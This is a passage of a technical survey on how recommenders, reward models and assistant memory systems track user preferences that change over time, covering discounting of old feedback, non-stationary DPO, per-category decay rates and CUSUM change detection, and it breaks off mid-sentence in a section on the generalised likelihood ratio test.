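# Tracking User Preferences That Change Over Time

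## Kinds of preference change and what a system observes

Many computer systems adapt to a person by learning from that person's past behaviour. A recommender picks songs or articles based on what the person played or read before. A chat assistant with memory keeps notes about its user and uses them to tailor its answers. Some developers train a reward model for each user, a function that scores how much that user would like an output. All of these systems rely on past evidence, which can become outdated as people change. Work on this problem draws on recommender research, the statistics of paired comparisons, and the branch of machine learning that studies concept drift, in which patterns in data shift over time.

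A user's preference state is what the user wants at a given moment. A system never observes it directly and has to infer it from behaviour. Most methods for learning preferences assume that preferences are stationary, meaning that they do not change over time.

### One log, several explanations

Suppose a user asks an assistant technical questions, and each time the assistant offers a detailed answer and a short one. Over three months, the user picks the detailed answer in 30 of 40 comparisons. Then, within ten days, the user picks the short answer in six of eight. At least six explanations fit this log.

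| Explanation | What may have happened | What the user will want next month |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden lasting change | A new job leaves little time for reading | Short answers |
| Preference drift | The user has slowly learned the subject and needs less explanation each week | Short answers, perhaps shorter still |
| Passing mood | A deadline falls this week | Detailed answers again |
| Different context | The user is travelling and reads on a phone | Detailed answers at a desk, short ones on the phone |
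| Noise | The user had no strong view on these eight pairs | Mostly detailed answers |
| Induced change | The assistant had begun to shorten its answers, and the user got used to it | Short answers, a wish that the system itself produced |

A large service cannot dismiss noise, because noise can make thousands of users look as if their preferences have changed. A user who still picks the short answer only a quarter of the time has about a 1 in 240 chance of picking it at least six times in eight. Among a million such users, roughly 4,200 would show this pattern in their latest eight choices without any change in what they want.

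*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) sorts changes by their shape over time. In a sudden switch, the preference jumps from one value to another at a moment called the change point. In a slow change, the preference can pass through intermediate values, or the person can alternate between an old interest and a new one until the old one fades. Old interests can also come back, as they do in fashion. A single odd observation is an outlier and requires no adaptation. Alternation is difficult for a system that follows one user, because in its first weeks it produces much the same log as a passing mood.

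The survey also separates a changed preference from a changed situation. Its example is a reader of property news looking for a flat. If a crisis fills the feed with articles about dwelling houses, the reader will open a different mix of articles even though their interests haven't changed. If the reader buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, they will respond differently to the same article. In the survey's notation, only the second case changes p(y|X), the probability of a response y given an input X. A system cannot detect this change from the inputs alone and needs feedback.

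This distinction is reliable only if X includes everything the preference depends on. A system that does not record whether the user is at a desk or on a phone will treat a change of device as a change of taste. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) uses simulated users whose preferred writing style is a fixed function of the document's source. A learner that ignored the source would record a change in preference whenever the source changed, even though the function stayed the same.

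*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) states the difficulty formally. It tests whether language models notice changed preferences in six months of conversation, and the best of 25 models answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. The user has K preference dimensions, such as the structure they like in emotional support, and the preference state at conversation t is the list of the current values of these dimensions, u_t = (v_t,1, …, v_t,K). A life event may change some of the values; otherwise the state stays the same. The model receives only the conversations, and the same conversations can fit several different sequences of states, so nobody can determine the right answer from a real log. HorizonBench therefore chooses the sequence of states first and generates the conversations from it. This makes the cause of each change certain, but the users are invented.

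### The feedback that reveals a preference

The evidence itself comes as choices, ratings, edits, statements and skips, and none of these is a clean reading of the preference state.

People don't always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of assistant responses to their own queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but lasting changes of mind are unlikely within three days, so most of the disagreement is probably noise or mood.

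Users do not fix everything they dislike, so a missing edit does not always mean they were satisfied. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) therefore includes a "weak" simulated user who acts on only some preferences at a time, for example by shortening a draft but leaving its tone alone. If a user edits this way, a correction that first appears in the fourth month may reflect a preference they had from the start.

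Users' statements carry more information, and most are negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted feedback from two public collections of chatbot conversations into five categories: praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting the error, and asking for clarification. They found that praise was rare. A rephrased request shows that the answer didn't satisfy the user, but often doesn't show which preference it failed to meet. Even a clear statement can stop being true. A user who once asked for long philosophical discussion and has since become a chief executive may now want direct advice but never have said so. The assistant then has an outdated preference, meaning one that the user once held and the system still stores.

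Skips are common but ambiguous. The streaming service Deezer counts a listen as positive feedback and a skip, usually within the first 30 seconds, as negative. According to Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), a listener becomes more likely to replay a song over about the first ten plays, then slowly less likely as they get bored of it. Replays are also very likely after about a day, often because the listener is back in the same situation, such as commuting. A skip on the fortieth play may therefore mean that the listener is tired of that song but still likes similar ones.

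### The Bradley-Terry model, fixed and time-dependent

The usual way to connect choices with a preference state is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a a number r(a), its reward to the user, and sets the probability that the user prefers a to b at

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 1.1 gives 75%. Under this model, even a user with perfectly stable preferences will sometimes choose inconsistently. If such a user picks the favoured response 80% of the time, two independent judgements of the same pair will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured the same agreement rate, so its result could occur without any change in preference.

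In this form r does not depend on time. Suppose the user with the two kinds of answer had a sudden, lasting change in preference. In the first 40 comparisons the user chose the detailed answer 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3, about 1.1, in favour of detail. After the change the gap is −1.1. A model with a fixed reward must fit all 48 comparisons with one gap. The user chose detail in 32 of them, so the best fit is ln 2, about 0.69, and the model predicts that the user will choose detail two times in three, when the true rate is now one in four.

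The fitted model cannot represent a reversal. It can only represent a user who likes detail less and often picks the "wrong" answer, and the six recent choices count among the errors. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that preference changes in a dataset "appear as label noise" to methods that assume stationarity. Such methods also weight old and new comparisons equally. At the new rate of choosing, the estimated gap would not fall to zero until this user had made 40 comparisons after the change.

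The remedy in principle is to let the reward depend on time:

P(a preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(a, t) − r(b, t)).

Son and colleagues use this version, the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, with the prompt as another input to r. It requires a date on every comparison and a limit on how r may move. Without that limit, the reward could take any value at any moment, so it would fit each past choice perfectly and predict nothing about the next one. Son and colleagues cap how much the reward can change over the whole record but allow it to jump within that cap. Li and colleagues instead hold the state constant between life events. These are substantive assumptions about people. A model whose state moves only at life events can represent slow drift only as a series of small jumps, and a model with no input for context will represent every change of context as a change of reward.

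### How much preferences move in practice

Which assumption is reasonable depends on how people's preferences change in practice, and few datasets follow the same people over months. Li and colleagues released one such dataset with HorizonBench. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, from food and daily rhythms to risk and work style, on a seven-point scale and forecast their own later ratings. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

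The main estimate uses 470 planned events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings. After 17.5% of them (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), between two and five of the six related ratings had moved by at least three points. Those ratings moved by 3.64 points on average, which on a seven-point scale is about the distance from mild dislike to strong liking.

The figure depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of one point, 69.6% of events count as having changed preferences, compared with 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four. Li and colleagues chose three points to capture large changes, which is sensible, but no threshold can separate a change that the event caused from the ordinary movement of ratings over two weeks. Separating them requires knowing how often ratings move as far when nothing has happened. The paper's appendix, which details the calibration,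 doesn't give this rate, and it leaves delayed and cancelled events out of the estimate.

The omission matters because ordinary movement could account for a good part of the result. If each of the six ratings had a 13% chance of moving three points or more, independently of the others, then two to five of them would do so after about 17.5% of events, even if the events had no effect. Whether the real chance is near 13% is unknown, but there is reason to expect a good deal of ordinary movement. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) attributes 74% of the variation in Reddit users' psychological profiles to differences within the same person, though *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out that this share includes measurement noise.

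So the 17.5% describes how often preferences changed after an event, from any cause. It is probably close to the upper limit on how often the events themselves caused such changes, though the definition leaves out events after which all six ratings moved. The released data would allow a better estimate, because participants also rated their six preferences again when the planned event did not happen. Comparing the two cases would give a first idea of the background rate, although people who cancel plans may differ from people who carry them out.

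The sample further limits the study, since 86.9% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40. Participants had also planned the events and expected them to affect the six preferences, so the study is less informative about illness, job loss or other shocks. Even at face value, fewer than one in five events produced a change of this size. When a user mentions a new job, an assistant therefore has reason to check a stored preference but little reason to delete it.

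### Little evidence from each person

Enough feedback would settle many of these questions for an individual user, but most users give very little. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. The developers wrote about 97 messages each but together gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 responses, roughly one rating for every two developers. An automatic tone classifier found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of messages, or about eight per developer over the nine weeks. Most of these signals were complaints, and in a manual check the classifier's labels matched human judgement 75% of the time.

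At that rate, keeping old evidence is risky, because a system needs a long time to outweigh it. *PEARL* (2026) describes how the problem can reinforce itself in systems that choose what to show next. A common type of learner tracks how much evidence it has about each feature of the options, and it experiments less with features it has plenty of evidence about. When a preference changes on one of those features, the learner keeps acting on the old estimate and rarely tries the alternatives that would correct it. The errors end up largest on the features the user cares about most.

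Discarding the old evidence also has drawbacks. Without the first 40 comparisons, the system in the example would have eight left, six of them in favour of short answers. The 95% confidence interval for the user's true rate of choosing short answers would then run from about 35% to 97%, so the user might still prefer detail. A reset would also discard much that is still true. *PEARL* gives the example of a moviegoer whose taste shifts from action to romance but who still cares about compelling storytelling. A system that forgot everything at the first sign of change would have to relearn that lasting preference from a handful of signals a month.

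## Giving old feedback less weight

Instead of deleting a user's old feedback, a system can keep all of it and reduce its influence with age. This requires only a date on each piece of feedback and a number that sets how fast the influence fades. That number is hard to choose because the right value depends on how fast the user's preferences are changing, which is unknown.

### Windows and decay curves

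The simplest method is the sliding window, in which the system fits its model to the last w observations, weights them equally and ignores everything older. Exponential discounting is smoother. It gives feedback from k time steps ago a weight of γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

The half-life, the age at which an observation's weight has fallen to one half, is ln 2/(−ln γ) steps. The effective memory is 1/(1−γ) steps, and the observations within it carry nearly two thirds of the total weight. At γ = 0.95, the half-life is 13.5 steps and the effective memory is 20.

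The user in the earlier example chose the short answer in 10 of 40 comparisons and then in 6 of 8. If each comparison counts as one step and the user's choices are evenly mixed within each period, the estimate depends on γ as follows.

| γ | Half-life, in comparisons | Effective memory, in comparisons | Estimated chance of choosing the short answer | Equally weighted comparisons with the same noise |
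|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No decay | All 48 | 33% | 48 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 43% | 33 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 54% | 19 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 | 67% | 9 |

If the change is lasting, the true figure is now 75% and γ = 0.8 comes closest. If the user only had a deadline that week, the figure will return to 25% and γ = 0.8 is the worst choice in the table. Choosing a discount factor means guessing in advance which explanation is more common, so the factor doesn't help to decide between them.

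A step can be one observation or a stretch of time. In *Forgetting Techniques for Stream-based Matrix Factorization in Recommender Systems*, Matuszyk, Vinagre and colleagues tested both kinds of window for individual users, keeping either the last N ratings or the ratings from the last N days. A window of days suits news, where interests change quickly, but it can be almost empty when a user returns from a long break. A window of ratings avoids this problem, though for an occasional user it may include ratings that are years old. To protect new users, the system forgot nothing until a user had given at least five ratings.

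The weight does not have to fall exponentially. In *Time-aware Collaborative Filtering with the Piecewise Decay Function*, Wu, Yeung and colleagues (2010) measured how the relevance of old behaviour falls over time, using 1.8 million bookmarks that 14,025 people saved on the site Delicious. They treated each person's latest bookmark as the current interest and calculated how strongly each earlier bookmark pointed to it rather than to other items. Relevance fell for about the first three hours, stayed almost level until about ten days, and then fell again. Wu and colleagues attribute the early fall to shifts of attention, and the later one to the pull of new items and slow changes in the person, such as age or profession.

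They then tested several decay curves by how often a recommender placed a user's latest bookmark among its top ten suggestions. Compared with a recommender that ignored dates, a window improved this rate by 25%, an exponential curve by 47%, and a curve built from the three observed phases by 63%. The absolute gains were small, with the rate rising from 1.0% of users without dates to about 1.7% with the best curve. Wu and colleagues also tuned each curve's settings on the same test bookmarks, which favours the three-phase curve because it has four settings to adjust and the others have one.

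A single rate of decay is awkward because it has to cover both attention and taste. The best window was about 116 days long, but the best exponential curve cut a bookmark's weight by nearly two thirds every 14 hours, so a ten-day-old bookmark counted for practically nothing. Attention had the greater effect on the top ten suggestions. On lists of 50, which have more room for older interests, the exponential curve did no better than the window.

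### The trade-off between lag and noise

Using a longer history of feedback makes the estimate of a preference less noisy but more out of date. To see how to balance the two, suppose the preference is a single number that drifts in one direction by δ per step. Each observation equals the preference's current value plus independent noise with variance σ², and the system averages the last w observations.

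The average age of those observations is about w/2 steps, so the estimate trails the true value by about δw/2. Squaring this gives the error from lag, δ²w²/4. Averaging w independent observations reduces the noise variance to σ²/w. The expected squared error is therefore about

δ²w²/4 + σ²/w.

Its derivative with respect to w is zero when δ²w/2 = σ²/w², which gives the best window:

w = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3).

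For σ = 1 and δ = 0.02, the best window is about 17 observations. Even then, the squared error is 0.088, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.3, which is as far as the preference moves in 15 steps.

The window's exact length matters little, as long as it is roughly right. A window of 10 steps gives a squared error of 0.11 and a window of 30 gives 0.12, but a window of 100 gives 1.01. Exponential discounting follows nearly the same formula. An effective memory of m steps has about the same lag and noise as a window of 2m steps, so the best effective memory here is between eight and nine steps, or γ ≈ 0.88.

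Choices between two options carry less information than the observations in this example. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one choice between evenly matched options gives about as much information about the reward gap as a direct measurement with a noise variance of 4. With the same drift, the best window grows from 17 observations to 27.

The formula also shows how much sparse feedback increases the error. Preferences usually drift over calendar time, regardless of how often the person uses the system. If one user gives an eighth as much feedback as another and their preferences drift at the same speed, the first user's best window is twice as long in weeks but holds a quarter as many observations. Even with that window, the squared error is four times as large.

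All this assumes steady drift at a known speed. After a sudden change, a window of w observations mixes old and new preferences until w new observations have arrived, unless the system detects the change and restarts. If the preference drifts randomly, a Kalman filter can adjust the discount as evidence arrives.

Theorists find a similar trade-off for recommenders that learn while choosing what to show. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) analyses a learner that divides T rounds into blocks of H rounds. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with the best choice at each moment. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most HP + dT/√H, where P is the total movement of the preferences and d is the number of features. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second, and the best length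 is (dT/P)^(2/3). If the drift rate P/T doubles, the best block length falls by 37%, as the best window length does. The resulting regret matches a known lower limit up to logarithmic factors, so no other way of forgetting could do much better in the worst case.

Experiments on real data show that short windows can make recommendations less accurate. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) compared GRU4Rec, a neural network, with V-SkNN, a simpler method that looks for similar past behaviour. GRU4Rec's recall in the top five suggestions (the share of the right items it found) was 5.7% higher than V-SkNN's when both trained on all the data, but 29.6% lower when both trained on only the last 14 days. Both methods got worse as the window shrank, GRU4Rec more so because, as the more flexible method, it needs more data. These windows contained the behaviour of many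 users, so a window on one person's feedback would hold far less data.

In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren rejected both windows and decay for Netflix film ratings. A user's shift in taste may show up in only a few ratings, so discarding old ones loses too much of the signal. The blog post *Time effects in recommendations* (2009) quotes Koren's "consistent finding" that predictions improved as the decay became more moderate. Koren instead kept every rating and modeled what had changed.

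Matuszyk and colleagues found that forgetting significantly improved recommendations on seven of eight datasets, compared with a system that kept learning but never deliberately forgot. However, several of the eleven forgetting methods they tested select feedback to forget by something other than age, such as how badly a new rating fits the user's profile. Their result is therefore better evidence for removing misleading feedback than for removing old feedback.

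Old behaviour can also help a model learn which items are similar, even if the user's taste has since changed. *Sliding Window Training* (2024) uses a sliding window to include older behaviour rather than to forget it. During training, the window moves back through each user's history, in some versions as far as 1,000 interactions. The resulting model did better on every measure than one trained only on a fixed window of recent interactions, including on measures of how well it had learned which items are similar. A person's listening from three years ago may be a poor guide to what they want today, but a model can still learn from it which songs go together. A system can therefore train its general model on the whole record and discount old behaviour only when estimating an individual's current taste.

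Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals point out in *Are We Forgetting Something?* that developers usually tune recommenders on a fixed dataset and largely neglect the question of which data the model should learn from.

### Discounting in language model training

Language models can learn from dated comparisons in the same way. A common training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly from pairs of responses and needs no separate reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt x, the response a that someone preferred, and the response a′ that they rejected. Training starts from a reference model π_ref and produces a new model π. DPO treats the change in a response's probability as a measure of its reward:

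r(x, a) = τ log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The constant τ controls how far the new model may move from the reference. When the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt, the last term cancels. The reward gap is then

h = τ log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − τ log(π(a′|x)/π_ref(a′|x)),

and the loss for one comparison is −log σ(h), where σ is now the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

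Son and colleagues change one thing in their version, Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO). They multiply the loss for a comparison from time step t by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the present:

L = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) log σ(h).

A comparison from the latest step has weight 1. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. It produces a single model for current preferences and keeps no record of how they changed.

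To choose γ, they describe the preferences at each step by a vector of d numbers, θ_t. Their cap on total change becomes a drift budget B, which limits the distance that this vector travels:

Σ ‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ ≤ B.

Their rule is γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), which gives an effective memory of √(dT/B) steps. More drift (larger B) shortens the memory, while more parameters (larger d) lengthen it because each parameter needs data. The rule assumes B is known, but working out how far a user's preferences have moved is much of the problem.

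For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove that the expected loss of reward is at most of order d·√B·n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods achieve a rate of n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data with drift, compared with four times as much without it. Even this slower improvement requires drift to taper off, because if preferences keep changing at a constant speed, B grows in proportion to the length of the record and a longer history does not lower the bound. The proof also requires a minimum number of comparisons at every time step, which few individual users would provide.

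Their synthetic experiment has d = 8 parameters and 100 time steps with 20 comparisons each. The preference vector stays still for 33 steps, turns 90 degrees over the next 33, and then stays still again. It travels a distance of π, so B ≈ 3.14. The rule gives γ ≈ 0.94 and an effective memory of 16 steps, or about 320 comparisons.

A single user who made one comparison per step would have 16 comparisons within that memory, or two per parameter. If older comparisons are also counted, with their lower weights, the estimate would be about as noisy as one from 31 equally weighted comparisons. If each step were a week, a developer in the Google study would give only about 14 recognisable signals in those 16 weeks.

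The large amount of data probably also explains why the exact value of γ hardly mattered in this experiment. Accuracy stayed above 80% for every tested value between 0.5 and 0.97. At γ = 0.5 the effective memory is only two steps, but in the experiment those two steps included 40 comparisons, while a user who makes one comparison per step would provide only two.

For the larger tests, Son and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, on preferences that they changed artificially. In one dataset, one reward model labelled the comparisons before a change point and a different one labelled the later comparisons. Models trained with NS-DPO ranked new pairs correctly more often than those trained with ordinary DPO, by as much as 20 percentage points, when the change came late and reversed nearly all the labels. The two methods did about equally well when the change reversed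 70% of the labels or fewer, and when nothing changed.

Much of the large gap comes from how much weight each method gives to old data. If the change comes at step 81 of 100, four fifths of the data show the old preference, and DPO learns that one. With the γ of 0.95 used in this test, NS-DPO gives the last 20 steps 64% of the weight, enough to shift the model towards the new preference. A complete reversal late in the record is the most favourable case for discounting. When preferences drifted gradually from average American opinions to those of another country, NS-DPO's accuracy was a little over 60%, compared with about 55% for DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could infer the trend made no meaningful difference.

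In a further experiment, Son and colleagues switched the labels from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety and set γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − t_cp), where t_cp is the true change point. For a change at step 81, γ is about 0.76. The formula always gives comparisons from before the change less than a hundredth of the weight of the newest ones, so the method is given almost exact information about which data to ignore. A deployed system would not have access to t_cp, so the results show what discounting can achieve with a well-chosen γ rather than how well it would work in use.

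The work is best read as an early result, since it used simulated drift and thousands of comparisons. Son and colleagues train once on a finished record, whereas the later theoretical paper *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) addresses a harder setting, in which the objective can change arbitrarily while comparisons keep arriving. It shows how to carry over guarantees from learners that receive richer feedback, but it does not increase the amount of data available from a single user.

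### Forgetting through continual updating

A system can also forget without an explicit discount factor, by continuing to learn. Suppose it moves its estimate a fixed fraction η of the way towards each new observation. An observation from k steps ago then has weight η(1−η)^k, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1 − η. A language model that keeps training on new conversations behaves loosely like this, except that new training mainly changes behaviour that conflicts with it.

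*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes SDPO, a method that trains a model in this way. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. SDPO shows the model the complaint and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its original answer. It then trains the model to use the words that became more likely more often, and the words that became less likely less often. The user doesn't have to rate anything, and an unrelated follow-up message produces almost no change.

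In one test of changing preferences, a simulated user gave feedback for 250 interactions and then switched to the opposite preference, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. In another test, three compatible preferences appeared 500 interactions apart, and the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. This is an advantage over discounting by age, which weakens every old preference even if nothing has contradicted it.

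The speed of learning depends on how much feedback the user gives. In a test with a fixed preference, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. The simulated users responded according to a set preference profile, but at the rate in the Google study, a developer would take about a year to send 50 informative messages. The experiments used language models to play the users and judge the answers. The reversal was clean and permanent, so the experiments do not show how the model would handle a user who has a bad week and then returns to normal.

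By contrast, *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) does not discount old feedback. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and records how the model's internal activity differs between its first reply in a conversation and a reply after the user has asked for revisions. It averages this difference over all of the user's conversations, counting each conversation equally, and adds the average to the model's activity when it answers a new question. Averaging is meant to cancel out the effects of topics, which vary between conversations, and keep what the user repeatedly asks for.

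In tests with 40 simulated users and 60 conversations each, a judge model preferred the adjusted responses. The best setting for the smaller of two models raised its Elo rating from 1,364 to 1,605, equivalent to winning about four comparisons in five. But each simulated user had a fixed profile, and equal weighting works best in that case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may be inconsistent across sessions and that averaging may then cancel conflicting signals.

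If a user reverses a preference after 60 conversations, the average still points in the old direction after 20 more, at half its former strength. It reaches zero only after 60 more. Giving older conversations less weight would speed this up, but would leave fewer conversations to average out the effects of topic.

### When age is a poor guide

Every method that discounts feedback by age assumes that older feedback is less likely to be valid, but this assumption often fails. A user may mention a nut allergy only once, in the first week, and a year later it is still the most important thing the assistant knows about that person's diet. Recent feedback can also mislead. Matuszyk and colleagues give the example of someone buying a present, which doesn't reflect the buyer's own taste even on the day of purchase.

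Exponential decay has a sensible interpretation. If preferences of a certain kind have the same chance of changing on any day, the probability that one of them still holds falls exponentially, and the half-life is the time by which half of them have changed. An allergy and a current craving therefore need very different half-lives. This interpretation also assumes that the user's silence carries no information, but silence does suggest a change if the user would probably have brought the subject up again. When someone who listens to jazz every week stops playing it, their taste may have changed, but someone who has mentioned an allergy has no reason to keep mentioning it.

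One remedy is to set a separate decay rate for each kind of preference. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) does this for an assistant's stored notes. A language model sorts each fact into one of eleven categories, each with its own half-life. The half-life is 19 days for facts about identity and relationships, 12 for health, 8 for hobbies, 6 for preferences and habits, and 4 for practical arrangements such as flights.

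These half-lives are far too short to describe how long such facts remain true. With a half-life of 12 days, a health fact keeps about 17% of its weight after a month and less than 0.01% after six months. The design treats chronic illness like identity, but even a half-life of 19 days leaves only about 0.14% of the weight after six months. If preferences really had a half-life of six days, half of them would change within a week, far more than the large changes in the HorizonBench survey suggest.

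Mullick and Tüzün use these weights to rank notes, not as probabilities. A note's score also depends on how well it matches the question, and frequent use helps a note persist. A question about allergies could therefore still bring up the old note. A request for a dinner recipe is riskier, because the old note matches it less closely and competes with newer notes about food.

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) uses three rates instead of eleven. Confidence in a stored belief is multiplied each day by e^(−0.01) if the belief is stable, e^(−0.1) if it belongs to a particular context, and e^(−0.5) if it is transient. The half-lives are about 69 days, 7 days and 33 hours, counted from the last time something confirmed the belief. An allergy filed as stable would keep about 17% of its weight after six months, more than 100 times as much as under the 19-day half-life in *Fortunate Recall*.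 After a year, it would keep only 3%. The two systems have much the same purpose, but their rates differ this widely because neither set is based on observations of how long people's preferences last.

When Hossain and colleagues tried learning the three rates from data, the rates converged towards a single value. The share of users' genuine changes that the system followed fell by 3.1 percentage points, so the team went back to fixed rates, which they had chosen by testing combinations on simulated conversations. Their test conversations last only 12 to 20 turns, which may be too short to distinguish a slow rate from a faster one.

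The evidence that separate rates help is mixed. In a test of 516 questions about 40 invented people, replacing them with a uniform rate in one version of Mullick and Tüzün's system reduced the share of questions it passed from 73% to 66% and raised the rate of outdated facts from 8% to 16%. But the exact rates made little difference. For ten of the eleven categories, the system retrieved nearly the same notes when the half-life was anywhere from a quarter to four times the chosen value, so the test cannot show whether six days is a better half-life for preferences than three weeks.

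A stricter comparison kept simple rules for replacing, expiring and withdrawing notes, but removed the categories and ranked notes only by how well they matched the question, with no penalty for age. The share of correct answers changed by 1.7 percentage points, within the margin of error, but the share of fabricated answers doubled from 12% to 24%. On BEAM, a test built by other researchers, a version with a single category gave 84 fabricated answers and the full system gave 72. On a second run, the figures were 76 and 75. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from knowing when a newer fact replaces an older one, which a decay rate does not show.

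For facts like allergies, it is safest not to reduce the note's weight over time and to remove the note only when the user contradicts it. Sorting notes into the right category is therefore critical. If the assistant files "I don't eat nuts" under preferences and habits instead of health, the six-day half-life leaves the note with 3% of its weight after a month.

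## Detecting the point at which a preference changed

A fixed discount factor reduces the weight of old feedback at the same rate whether or not the user's preferences have changed. A change detector keeps all of a user's feedback as long as the current model predicts it, and replaces the model only when recent feedback stops fitting. If this works, the system can use a long history while preferences are stable and start fresh after they change. The detector also estimates the change point, which Son and colleagues had to supply to their method in one experiment.

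After each response, a detector tests whether a change in preference would explain the recent feedback better than the old model does. Detectors differ mainly in what they assume about the new preference and in how they handle uncertainty about when it began.

### CUSUM

The best-known detector is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score of the evidence for a change.

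Suppose an assistant suggests recipes and its user accepts 80% of them. The developers want to know if that rate falls to 40%. A rejection has a probability of 0.2 at the old rate and 0.6 at the new one, so it is three times as likely after a change and adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the score. An acceptance is half as likely after a change, so it subtracts ln 2, or 0.69. The score has a floor at zero. Without the floor, a long stable period would push it far below zero, and a later change would take a long time to show. The general rule for a response x_t is

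S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(p_new(x_t)/p_old(x_t))),

and the detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h.

Suppose h = 4.6 and the score starts at zero. If the user rejects a recipe, accepts one, rejects two, accepts one and then rejects three, the score goes 1.10, 0.41, 1.50, 2.60, 1.91, 3.01, 4.11, 5.21. The alarm comes at the eighth response. The estimated change point is the last time the score was zero, just before the first rejection.

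At the new rate, the score rises by an average of 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.38 per response, so the typical delay is 4.6/0.38, or about 12 responses. At the old rate, it falls by an average of 0.33 per response, and only an unlucky run of rejections can trigger an alarm. A general result guarantees an average of at least e^h responses before a false alarm. That lower bound is about 100 here, but the true average is roughly 600.

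The calculation assumes that the developers guessed the new rate correctly. If acceptance falls only to 65%, the score still drifts downwards on average, and only a chance run of rejections will trigger the detector. Small changes take many responses to detect even when the guess is right. A CUSUM built for a fall from 80% to 70%, with the same threshold, needs well over 100. A single score also detects changes in only one direction, so developers who want to catch increases too must run a second one.

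### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but makes false alarms much more common. For the recipe example, the figures are approximately as follows.

| Threshold | Average delay, in responses | Guaranteed average before a false alarm | Actual average before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| 4.6 | 12 | 100 | 600 |
| 6.9 | 18 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

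Every six responses of added delay make false alarms ten times rarer. That is worthwhile for a busy recommender, but six responses take a long time to collect for a rarely used preference. If the assistant suggests one recipe a week, 12 responses take nearly three months, during which the user rejects about seven recipes. At the rate in the Google study, a developer would take more than three months to give 12 recognisable signals, even if all of them concerned the same preference. If only a quarter did, the delay would be about a year.

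A lower threshold is hard to justify on a large service. With a million users who each respond once a week, lowering the threshold from 4.6 to 2.3 raises the number of false alarms from about 1,700 a week to about 17,000. The reliability of an alarm also depends on how often preferences change. If they change about once every 600 responses, half of all alarms are false at the higher threshold and about ten in eleven are false at the lower one.

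The decision about whether a preference has changed can be close, as it is for the user who switched from detailed to short answers. Suppose a CUSUM tests whether this user's rate of choosing short answers has risen from a known 25% to 75%. Each short answer adds 1.10 and each detailed one subtracts 1.10. The last eight choices were six short answers and two detailed ones, a net gain of 4.4, so with a threshold of 4.6, whether there is an alarm depends on their order. An alarm would mean only that the recent choices fit the old rate badly, which a week of deadlines could cause just as easily as a new job.

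### Comparing two windows

A window test compares the average of the most recent responses with the average of the responses before them and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a set amount. It does not require guessing the new rate.

Comparing recent responses with earlier ones is unreliable when the windows are short. Suppose the recipe assistant compares the last ten responses with the ten before and raises an alarm if acceptances have fallen by at least four. With a steady acceptance rate of 80%, false alarms occur at 2.4% of checks. If the rate really falls to 40%, the test is most likely to detect it when the recent window holds only responses from after the change and the earlier window only responses from before it, but even then it raises an alarm only about 60% of the time. As the windows move on, responses from after the change fill the earlier window too and the difference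 disappears, so a test that misses the change at first may never detect it.

The generalised likelihood ratio test, or GLRT, tries every possible split instead of one fixed pair of windows. For n yes-or-no responses, it calculates

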